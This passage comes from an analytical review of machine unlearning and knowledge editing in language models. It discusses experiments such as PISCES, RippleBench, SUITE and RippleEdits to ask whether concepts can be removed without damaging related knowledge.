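| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

For the last column, the researchers trained the edited model on text about the concept, after removing any passage that answered a test question. If the model could then answer the questions, it had presumably kept the knowledge somewhere. PISCES does much better than RMU on this test, although the edited model still regains half to two thirds of its original score. Before this training, the two methods are practically tied on Llama, given margins of error of about five points on similar subjects.

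The "similar subjects" are also less informative than their name suggests. For Harry Potter, they include *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel, which resemble Harry Potter, but facts about them neither support nor follow from facts about him. A model could keep everything it knows about hobbits and still end up with a damaged concept of WIZARD.

How well PISCES works depends on the concept. It did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features in the autoencoder, and worse on uranium, which didn't. Across the eleven concepts tested in Gemma, the better the features matched the target, the less of the concept the model retained (a correlation of −0.72). Removing a concept tended to damage general knowledge more when it required editing more features. Eleven concepts is a small sample, but the weaker result on uranium is discouraging because uranium is the closest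 of them to what safety researchers worry about.

Concepts in image generators also vary in how many features they involve. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which removes concepts by suppressing features, finds that nudity and the style of Van Gogh involve few features, while churches and parachutes involve many scattered ones. Parachutes were harder to remove. Removing even a compact concept can also remove a neighbor, since a generator with nudity suppressed sometimes left people out of its images entirely.

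### Vectors that carry a concept

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched the weights of two language models for single vectors that encode a concept. The models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, each have 352,256 candidate vectors in their MLP layers. The researchers worked out which words each vector makes the model more likely to produce. For one vector, these include "Harry", "wand", "Ministry" and fragments of "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort". GPT-4 then scored the candidates, and the researchers inspected the best and kept 375.

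They then added random noise to each vector and kept the vector only if the noise changed the model's answers a lot for that concept and little for others. About a quarter failed this test, although the words these vectors promoted had looked right. The 285 that passed are called concept vectors.

Hong and colleagues next applied standard unlearning methods and checked whether the vectors had changed. Methods based on further training made the model much worse at answering questions about the target, but the cosine similarity between each vector and its original stayed at about 0.999. In Llama, the vectors also still promoted almost exactly the same words. The methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge and left this trace of it.

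Damaging the concept vector directly was more selective than gradient difference, a common unlearning method that lowers performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set. Hong and colleagues scored how closely a model's answers overlapped with its original ones, from 0 to 1. With one vector damaged, Llama scored 0.53 on the target concept and 0.95 on unrelated concepts. After gradient difference, Llama scored 0.13 and 0.24, so its answers about unrelated concepts had also changed greatly.

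This is good evidence that some concepts are stored at least partly in a removable unit. A score of 0.53 means that much of the model's knowledge of the target was stored elsewhere, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose concepts because each had a clean vector, so the experiment can't show how many concepts have one. A concept spread thinly over thousands of vectors would have been left out of the benchmark.

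### Features with side effects

Finding a feature that responds only to one concept may not be enough. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated several hundred thousand sentences that varied in tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment (positive or negative) and subject (news, science, fantasy or other). Because they had generated the sentences, they knew the correct labels. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activity of Gemma-2-2B and the tiny Pythia-70M.

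Most features responded to just one of the four concepts, but each concept was usually spread over several features, and it generally took about ten to identify a concept as well as possible. So far this looks promising for removal, since a developer could find those features and delete them.

The researchers then picked the feature that best tracked each concept, raised it to five times its normal maximum, and measured what else changed. They define a feature's selectivity as

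$$\frac{|\text{change in the target concept}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{changes in the other concepts}|}.$$

When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training sentences, average selectivity in Gemma ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the kind of autoencoder. The side effects together were therefore about two to four times as large as the intended effect. This measure is harsh, because many small side effects can together exceed one large intended effect, and the best features scored considerably higher. Even so, turning up a feature for one concept, such as science, should not change an unrelated one, such as tense.

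Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features were interfering with each other by raising two at once. The combined effect almost exactly equaled the sum of the separate effects, so the features barely interacted. Each feature had several effects of its own. Two features can therefore occupy separate parts of the space and still influence the same behavior.

These results seem to conflict with those of PISCES, perhaps because the two studies chose features differently. Mueller and colleagues chose the features that best detected a concept in the input, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose those that affected the right words in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that these two kinds of features hardly overlap. Tense and sentiment may also be unusually hard to isolate because, unlike golf, they appear in almost every sentence.

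### Whether it helps to know the location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that they could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where the standard methods had located it. This challenged researchers' long-standing assumption that finding where a fact is stored would show them where to edit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested the same assumption for removal in controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) and concluded that it doesn't hold. However, Guo, Syed and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) that removal was more robust when they targeted the components that look up facts, though the result depends heavily on how researchers locate those components.

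Nobody knows where a model trained in the ordinary way keeps a fact, so a failure in any of these studies could mean that knowing the location is useless or that the researchers had the wrong location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained models on their email addresses, phone numbers and other details. Training on text about one group could change only a randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights, with a different 5 percent for each group.

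They then tried to remove three of the groups with existing unlearning methods, and scored how well the resulting changes singled out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten almost everything. A simple method that was given the location scored 0.915, as expected. More usefully, it kept more of the other people's details, and fewer of the removed addresses came back after further training on other personal data. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, however, the best existing method held up equally well.

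So knowing where a model stores a piece of knowledge can help remove it, but current methods don't find that location. In this case, the researchers had placed the knowledge there themselves, and Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. One response is to confine dangerous knowledge to chosen weights during training, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does.

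Location may also matter at the coarser level of layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knowledge removed in one language often remains available in others. Changing the late layers failed to remove it, and changing the early ones ruined the model's command of languages. Changing the layers that represent different languages in similar ways removed the knowledge in up to twelve languages, after training on only three. This suggests that these layers store something closer to a concept than to a word, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own place within them.

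### Are meanings built from features?

The feature composition view, as Grindrod calls it, is that a model builds the meanings of words out of features. Grindrod argues that the evidence doesn't support it. If it were right, it would revive the old theory that concepts have definitions. The meaning of "king", for example, might combine features for masculinity, royalty and leadership. Researchers found a hint of this in 2013, when they subtracted the word vector for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to "queen". Removing a concept might then be a matter of removing the right features.

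The quickest argument for the view is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from the shared ones. "Golf" and "wolf" would have several strips in common, but the strips wouldn't be parts of either word's meaning. In the same way, features could be parts of a pattern of activity without being parts of a meaning.

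The analogy refutes the quick argument. It is less convincing as a description of features, because people can usually say what a feature responds to, but nobody could say what a strip of paper responds to. Grindrod grants that this counts in favor of the composition view.

Two experiments weaken the labels as evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but forced each of the autoencoder's directions to stay near a random starting point. These features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They did equally well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of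 changing one property of a thing while keeping the others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

The second result is weaker than it looks. "Near" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, and a direction that meets this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a different, learned direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. They describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

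In another experiment, they made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common, even though they reproduced the data fairly well. Specialist knowledge is rare in ordinary text, so an autoencoder may well have no feature for the concept a developer most wants to remove.

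PISCES provides a better test of the analogy than any label does. Throwing away the strips that make up "olf" would destroy both "golf" and "wolf". But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues deleted features for a concept, the model lost most of what it knew about that concept and kept most of what it knew about similar ones. Features correspond to meaning far better than strips of paper do. This shows that a feature can stand for golf, but not that GOLF is built out of other features, as the composition view claims.

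Grindrod's stronger argument is based on the features themselves. In one small model, four features account for nearly all the activity on "growing" in Ishmael's phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that go with a first-person speaker, and verbs about the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all of the meaning, so the others add little, much as in the residuum problem about RED and COLOR. Other features respond to things like air conditioning systems or a keyword in computer code, and are unlikely to be components of anything else.

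Larger autoencoders don't help separate concepts. A small one might have separate features for red, blue, circle and square. A larger one may instead learn "red circle" and "blue square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two. Similarly, it may replace a feature for women's names with one for women's names other than Lily. Newer designs reduce these problems by making some features more general, but Grindrod finds that even those features don't look like basic meanings. One autoencoder had 34 million features, far more than English has words.

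Grindrod notes that a list of millions of labeled features with no stated relations among them looks rather like atomism. He answers that similar features lie close together, as those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall do. He proposes treating features as further points in the same network of similarities as words, so that each gets its meaning from its relations to the rest. This requires the features to be countable, but a continuous space has infinitely many directions between Keller and Goodall. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful lies between them, which seems right for people but less obviously so for shades of color.

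An atomist needn't accept the last step. A good map puts Lyon closer to Geneva than to Tokyo, but Lyon's place on the map doesn't make it the city it is. Likewise, training might place two features close together because they stand for similar things, and their contents could still be independent. Grindrod has shown that features are compatible with holism and are poor candidates for the parts of definitions, but not that a feature would mean something else if its neighbors disappeared.

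### Stored together or related in meaning

In a language model it's hard to tell whether removing one concept damages another because their meanings are related or because they share weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough to read directly. Each has two layers and learns to recognize when a logical formula is true, such as

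$$(x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3 \land x_4) \lor (x_5 \land x_6 \land x_7 \land x_8).$$

Each clause in parentheses plays the part of a concept, and a researcher can see in the first layer's weights which neurons detect it.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to remove a clause, each time making sure that the network could no longer recognize it but still recognized the others. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause and then shifts the original network's weights in the opposite direction. Both methods left the clause's pattern in the weights almost unchanged. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on everything except the target clause.

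The researchers then trained each network further on the *other* clauses only. In some formulas the clauses had no variables in common, like the two above. In others they overlapped, as TIGER and ZEBRA overlap in Shumailov and colleagues' example because both include STRIPED. The table shows how often the network learned to recognize the removed clause again:

| Method | No shared variables | Shared variables |
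|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

A removed clause was more likely to return when its content overlapped with that of other clauses, but it often returned even when they had nothing in common, apparently because the same neurons served several clauses. The weights moved almost straight back along the path by which the removal had changed them, rather than drifting at random. Shared neurons and related content therefore both had an effect, and the experiment could separate the two because its designers chose which clauses overlapped.

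Distillation shows that a network can lose one of these concepts and keep the rest. That is encouraging, but the clauses were designed to be independent, so recognizing one never required recognizing another. A clause does depend on its variables, and no network could keep it intact after losing the ability to detect one of them.

LACUNA examines the opposite case, in which related knowledge is stored in different weights. One set of weights held facts about invented people to be forgotten, and another held facts about invented people to be remembered. The tests covered a different kind of detail for each group. AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to leave other facts unchanged, still couldn't remove knowledge of one group without harming knowledge of the other almost as much. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to the similar structure of the two sets of data.

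Storing a concept in its own place is therefore not enough to make it removable. It may not be necessary either, since PISCES can often separate concepts that share a vector. Separate storage also wouldn't determine which other concepts a concept depends on. A network could store BACHELOR and UNMARRIED in entirely different weights, but if grasping BACHELOR requires grasping UNMARRIED, deleting UNMARRIED would still leave the model without BACHELOR.

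## What unlearning does to knowledge near the target

Unlearning usually damages some knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and subjects close to the target tend to be damaged most. This could happen because the subjects are related in meaning, because the model stores them together, or because the unlearning method is imprecise. Damage caused by related meaning should appear with every method and model, so damage that varies with either needs another explanation.

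### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Each step changes the weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the unwanted text, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the model gives a word probability $p$, its loss on that word is $-\log p$, which has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. It can go on changing the weights long after the model has lost the knowledge, and by then it is mostly ruining the model's command of language. Developers usually stop early or add ordinary training on a retain set (gradient difference).

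RMU changes a model's internal activity instead of its output. Li and colleagues pushed that activity from expert toward novice. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use a version in which the direction $u$ is random. Training then minimizes a quantity of the form

$$\lVert h(\text{unwanted}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(\text{wanted}) - h_0(\text{wanted}) \rVert^2,$$

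where $h$ is the activity at one layer, $h_0$ is the activity there before unlearning, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term scrambles the activity on the forget set, so later layers have little to work with. The second holds the activity on the retain set in place.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model itself to classify which continuations belong to the unwanted subject, then trains a small addition to the weights that makes those continuations less likely. For example, after "Harry's best friends are Ron and", "Hermione" should become less likely and other names more likely. The goal is a model that writes fluently but like someone who has never heard of the subject. The paper reports near-random scores on the erased subjects and little change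 on unrelated tests, but those tests can't detect damage to neighboring concepts.

### Measuring damage by distance

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to find out what else a model loses when it unlearns hazardous biology. Let $U(\theta, c)$ be the share of questions about a concept $c$ that the model $\theta$ answers correctly. If unlearning turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$, the loss on $c$ is

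$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c).$$

The damage at distance $x$ from a target $t$ is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\Delta(c) \mid d(t,c) = x\,].$$

Rinberg and colleagues call this the ripple effect and define it as a curve, whereas most evaluations give one score for forgetting and one for everything else. Other researchers use the same phrase for the logical consequences of an edit.

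The curve is based on 352,961 different multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 first named the topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which produced 584 seed topics. Each seed was matched with the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text, and Claude wrote five questions about each article. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include other influenza viruses. "Rhinovirus" comes between 50th and 100th and "Herd immunity" between 250th and 500th, and after that the list drifts to unrelated articles such as "Lists of films". Online workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time when they compared a topic from the closest ten with a distant one, but did no better than chance when both topics were distant.

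Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B. All eight made the model less accurate near the target, and under nearly all of them the loss shrank with distance. Under ELM it shrank smoothly. Gradient difference and TAR, a method meant to make unlearning hard to undo, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier researchers had reported only minimal losses when they tested the same unlearned models on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. The damage also depended on when training stopped. As training continued, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered.

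The researchers then applied ELM to three more models, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU to Zephyr-7B. For each method, the curve was almost the same in every model. We would expect this agreement if the target and its neighbors were tied by meaning, but also if the models had similar training data, which could lead them to store related subjects together in similar ways. We wouldn't expect a tie of meaning to produce the large differences between methods. If removing the target made some nearby loss unavoidable, that loss could be no larger than the loss from the least harmful method, provided that the method had really removed the target.

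I would be cautious about the far end of the curve.

The models had unlearned all the hazardous biology at once, but RippleBench measures distance from one seed at a time. Each question appears at about eight distances on average, so a question 600 places from one seed may be five places from another. Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances, and if they had counted only the shorter one, the damage might have appeared to stop sooner. The answer key is also uneven, with C correct 44 percent of the time and D 8 percent. Rinberg and colleagues say this doesn't matter because both models answer the same questions, but it could matter if unlearning changes which letter a model picks when it doesn't know the answer.

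### Why close questions survive

RippleBench's other main result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench's questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact.

The gap may instead mean that the method removed only expert knowledge, as Li and colleagues intended, since WMDP tests expert knowledge and RippleBench's questions come from encyclopedia articles. The effect must also extend beyond particular test items, because models did about as badly on Li and colleagues' unpublished questions. The gap is also smaller when Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by text similarity instead of by rank.

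For RMU, though, there is good evidence of shallow forgetting. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 loss of the American space shuttle Challenger. After RMU, the model revealed only 4 percent of the facts in answer to direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. But it revealed all of them when the questions were reversed, for instance when asked which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

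The two RippleBench results are compatible because a method can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. For example, a method that mainly disrupts text containing virologists' vocabulary will impair answers to harmless questions that use those words, but leave knowledge of the target accessible through questions that use different words.

### Methods that react to words

Peleg and colleagues tested for this kind of damage with SUITE, a benchmark that sorts the knowledge to keep into 16 tiers by closeness to the target. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers the shuttle itself, including the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, other space missions and other accidents. The researchers first trained each method on a simple dataset, with direct questions about the disaster and retain questions that didn't include the closest tier. The percentages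 of correct answers were:

| | Closest tier | Next five tiers | Other ten tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 |

Under RMU, the model lost everything in the closest tier and almost nothing beyond it. The lost knowledge included when a shuttle first flew, which doesn't depend on knowing how it was destroyed, so this sharp boundary isn't the one a molecularist would expect. The training data caused much of the damage. When Peleg and colleagues added questions about the shuttle that the model should still answer, and others that only resembled the forbidden ones, the average score on all the knowledge to keep rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent under gradient difference, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model.

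Better data didn't remove the problem entirely. The researchers then had the model unlearn three more topics in turn and averaged the results over all four. In the closest tier, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 17.3 percent with gradient difference and to 38.7 percent with JensUn++, their own method, which trains the model to refuse politely.

Some failures involved only the word "Challenger". After training on the simple dataset, most methods left the model unable to say which letter in the word is the first to appear twice. RMU disrupted the model whenever the word was capitalized, even in unrelated contexts, but had no effect when it was lowercase.

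Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found something similar with MMLU. They replaced one wrong option in each question with a term common in the forget set, so that a question about abstract algebra might offer the name of a viral enzyme as an answer. This change lowered accuracy from 61.0 to 49.7 percent after unlearning with RMU, but raised it slightly, from 57.8 to 58.5 percent, after gradient ascent. Algebra and viruses are unrelated in meaning, so the loss with RMU must come from the method.

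BLUR also tests prompts that combine a question the model should no longer answer with one it should still answer. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remained after unlearning. On questions about Harry Potter and other fiction, the score after gradient ascent was 0.31 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.14 when it shared a prompt. They don't report the original model's score on the combined prompts, so part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once.

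Other cases have no obvious right answer. Hu and colleagues ask how a model without knowledge of biological weapons should respond to a question about treating migraines with Botox. The question is medical, but Botox is a toxin that could in principle be used as a weapon.

### Separating biology from other subjects

To test the role of shared storage more directly, Wybitul and colleagues varied how thoroughly the network mixed the subjects, while keeping the subjects and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up about 3.7 percent of the text.

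In every layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During a special phase of training, biology articles could change only these components. The model processed a tenth of the other articles with the components switched off, and the rest in the ordinary way. Across the six models, this phase took up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of training. The technique, called selective gradient masking, can also remove knowledge, but here it served only to vary the separation. Measurements of the final layer confirmed that biology became more distinct from other subjects as the phase grew longer, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 percent.

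Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to all six models. The first two were RMU and a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. The third, weight divergence regularization, trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The researchers compared results at the same point, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 1.5.

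At that point, the ordinary model had lost about 4 times as much of the knowledge meant to be retained as the most separated models had under gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence it had lost about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error. The text and the method were the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference between models. Meaning can't explain it either, because biology has the same relation to history or geography whichever model learns it.

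The experiment can't isolate which change in the network made the difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that altering the training procedure may have affected more than the separation between subjects. Their procedure also concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make it easier to remove whether or not its representations overlap with those of other subjects. The experiment also tested a whole subject in very small models, and a single concept in a large model might behave differently.

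The results for medicine, chemistry and earth science are more relevant to neighbors, because these subjects have real conceptual ties to biology and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. Under gradient ascent, the ordinary model lost about 4 times as much of this knowledge as the separated ones did. About three quarters of its loss was therefore avoidable, and conceptual ties can explain at most the remaining quarter. The same trend was weaker under weight divergence, and there was no clear pattern under RMU.

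Part of the damage may be avoidable only because the model learned CELL twice, once for biology and once for medicine. This could happen because the special training taught the rest of the network to work without the biology part. Removing the biology copy would then spare medical knowledge, but it wouldn't show that medical knowledge doesn't depend on CELL.

The training text can also link facts in a model. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people and then tried to remove some of those facts. Removal was much harder when a paragraph combined facts to forget with facts to keep than when each fact had its own sentence. The facts were the same in both cases, so their meanings and logical relations can't explain the difference. Such links need not reflect meaning at all, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge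 Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes damage to knowledge of people or things with no apparent connection to the target.

### Why damage grows with overlap

A simple mathematical model shows how shared weights can produce damage that fades with distance. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, consider linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. They delete one example $x_f$ by gradient ascent and look at a retained example $x_q$. Compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, the expected squared error on $x_q$ is higher by approximately

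$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2 \; c\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$ measures the overlap between the two examples, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$.

As an illustration, let every example have length 1, let $\sigma^2$ be 1, and take ten steps of size 0.05. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1.1, so after ten steps it is about 2.594 times its original size, an increase of 1.594 times. The retained example picks up a share of this increase in proportion to its overlap, and squaring gives the extra error:

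| Overlap with the deleted example | Extra squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 |

The squared error was initially about 1, so it roughly triples for the closest example and hardly changes for one with an overlap of 0.1. The damage fades with distance because all the examples use the same weights, even though nothing in this model has a meaning.

Dolgova and Stich compare unlearned models with retrained ones, which excludes any loss that a clean removal would also cause. They call the remaining loss localized collateral forgetting, and they found it in image classifiers too. In one experiment, they deleted half of the couch pictures from a dataset with 100 kinds of object. A model retrained without them recognized 99.7 percent of the remaining couch pictures, while a model unlearned by gradient ascent recognized only 66.6 percent. The unlearned model's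 accuracy on all the retained pictures was still 98.6 percent, so most of the damage didn't show in the average.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to the training signal. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the right answer on the deleted couch pictures, and another common method gives them random labels, but a model retrained without those pictures would still recognize nearly half of them. They therefore trained a small model on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and used its predictions as labels for the deleted ones. Accuracy on the remaining couches was then 97.4 percent, so most of the damage came from the unlearning method and was not necessary for forgetting the deleted pictures.

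Language models show a similar pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set suffered the largest changes. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets from them, each with 50 passages. They had two models unlearn each set by three methods, and in every combination the damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the same topic and smallest on other topics. For Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent, they also gave the model a multiple-choice quiz:

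| | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Distance from the target appears to matter more when measured by perplexity than by quiz scores. After gradient ascent, the model lost 3.6 points on quiz questions about the same topic and only slightly less, 2.9 points, on unrelated ones. It also kept most of the knowledge it was supposed to lose, so gradient ascent had harmed its general ability to predict text more than it had removed specific knowledge. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, multiplied perplexity on the forget set by at most 1.65, whereas gradient ascent multiplied it by almost 13 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

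Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. Their predictor used only properties of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and position in a separate model's embedding space. The most useful single property was the distance between the center of the forget set and the center of the set at risk. This suggests that developers could identify risky removals in advance, but how reliably is unclear. For UNDIAL, they report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of at least 0.86 in one analysis and only 0.59 in another that supposedly follows the same procedure.

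The distance between texts can predict which other knowledge unlearning affects without using the model's weights, but it can't show whether that knowledge is affected because it is similar in meaning to the target or because it is stored in a similar way. Texts with similar meanings also share words and topics, and a network trained on them will probably store them in similar ways.

### Is any of the damage due to meaning?

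RippleBench finds a loss of knowledge close to the target under all eight methods, and this is the best candidate for a loss that has to follow from removing the target. Some of the questions about these nearby topics may well require a concept that the model has lost. But RippleBench ranks topics only by how similar their articles are, and nobody running these experiments listed in advance which neighbors would have to be lost with the target.

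A different test is whether a model can lose one use of a concept and keep another. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples involving the same concept, covering 68 concepts such as encryption, automation and social media. They trained models on both halves, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half. They measured separation as the model's helpfulness on harmless questions minus its harmfulness on harmful ones, both rated by another model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best method, RMU, scored 0.31, while a model trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62.

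The harmless use of a concept can therefore survive without the harmful behavior, and current methods fall well short of what is possible. The result is weaker evidence about knowledge than about behavior, because Llama was already unlikely to give harmful answers before Kale and Harris trained it, perhaps because it refused. The comparison model may have had just as much knowledge but never learned the harmful behavior.

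The model affected which concepts separated well more than the method did. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. If the concept's meaning tied its harmless uses to its harmful ones, it should have been similarly hard to separate in both models, so training history seems a more likely explanation.

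Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the damage by restricting how the weights could change. The method records a model's internal activity on harmless questions that closely match the harmful ones, and allows only changes that preserve the main patterns in that activity. These patterns took up only 8 percent of the available dimensions on average, which left most dimensions free for removing the concept. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, and it still answered all the matching harmless questions correctly. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent, so most of the concept remained, which makes its neighbors much easier to protect.

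## Whether editing one fact changes the facts that follow from it

Researchers can use knowledge editing to look for knowledge that fails to change when it should, whereas the unlearning experiments looked for unintended changes. If a model's beliefs are tightly linked, giving it a new belief should also change whatever follows from that belief. If only the edited fact changes, either the links are weaker than a holist would expect or the edit never gave the model a new belief.

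### How an edit works

An edit usually starts from a triplet such as (Ben, mother, Ann). It keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object, so that the model completes "Ben's mother is" with "Diane". The best-known editors change the weights of the MLP layers. They record the model's internal activity $k$ at the subject's name, just before a chosen layer, and search for an output $m$ from that layer that would lead the model to answer "Diane". Then they change the layer's weights $W$ by an amount $\Delta$ so that

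$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx m.$$

The smallest change that achieves this exactly is

$$\Delta = \frac{(m - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2}.$$

ROME, an early editor, makes a more refined version of this change. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve a sample of other knowledge. MEND instead trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into an edit.

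The formula also shows what the edit does to other questions. A question with activity $k'$ at the same point gets a different output from the layer, and the difference is

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k \cdot k'}{\lVert k \rVert^2}\,(m - Wk).$$

The effect depends on how much $k'$ overlaps with $k$, and the formula does not represent what follows from the new fact. Models process text from left to right, so every question that starts with Ben's name produces the same activity at that name, regardless of the words after it. The edit could therefore disturb the model's answer about Ben's birthplace but hardly affect its answer about the brother of Diane's son.

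### A new mother for Ben

Suppose that Ben and his sister Emma are the children of Ann and Carl. Ann's mother is Helen, and Carl's mother is Joan. Diane has a son, Frank, by another man, and her mother is Irene. If a developer changes Ben's mother from Ann to Diane and keeps everyone else's parents the same, the answers should be:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ben's maternal grandmother? | Helen | Irene |
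| Who are Diane's children? | Frank | Frank and Ben |
| Who are Ann's children? | Ben and Emma | Emma |
| Is Frank Ben's brother? | No | Yes, a half-brother |
| Is Emma Ben's sister? | Yes | Yes, but a half-sister |
| Who is Ben's paternal grandmother? | Joan | Joan |
| Who is Emma's mother? | Ann | Ann |

Emma is the hardest case. A model that removed every link between Ben and Ann's family would no longer identify Emma as his sister, which she still is because they have the same father.

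### The RippleEdits test

The standard test of such consequences is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use "ripple effect" to mean the further changes that an edit requires, not the damage that RippleBench measures. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules by hand to specify which relations depend on which others. For example, a person's siblings, aunts and uncles depend on who their mother is.

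The test has six criteria. The table applies four of them to Ben and gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL, an early model from OpenAI:

| Criterion | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
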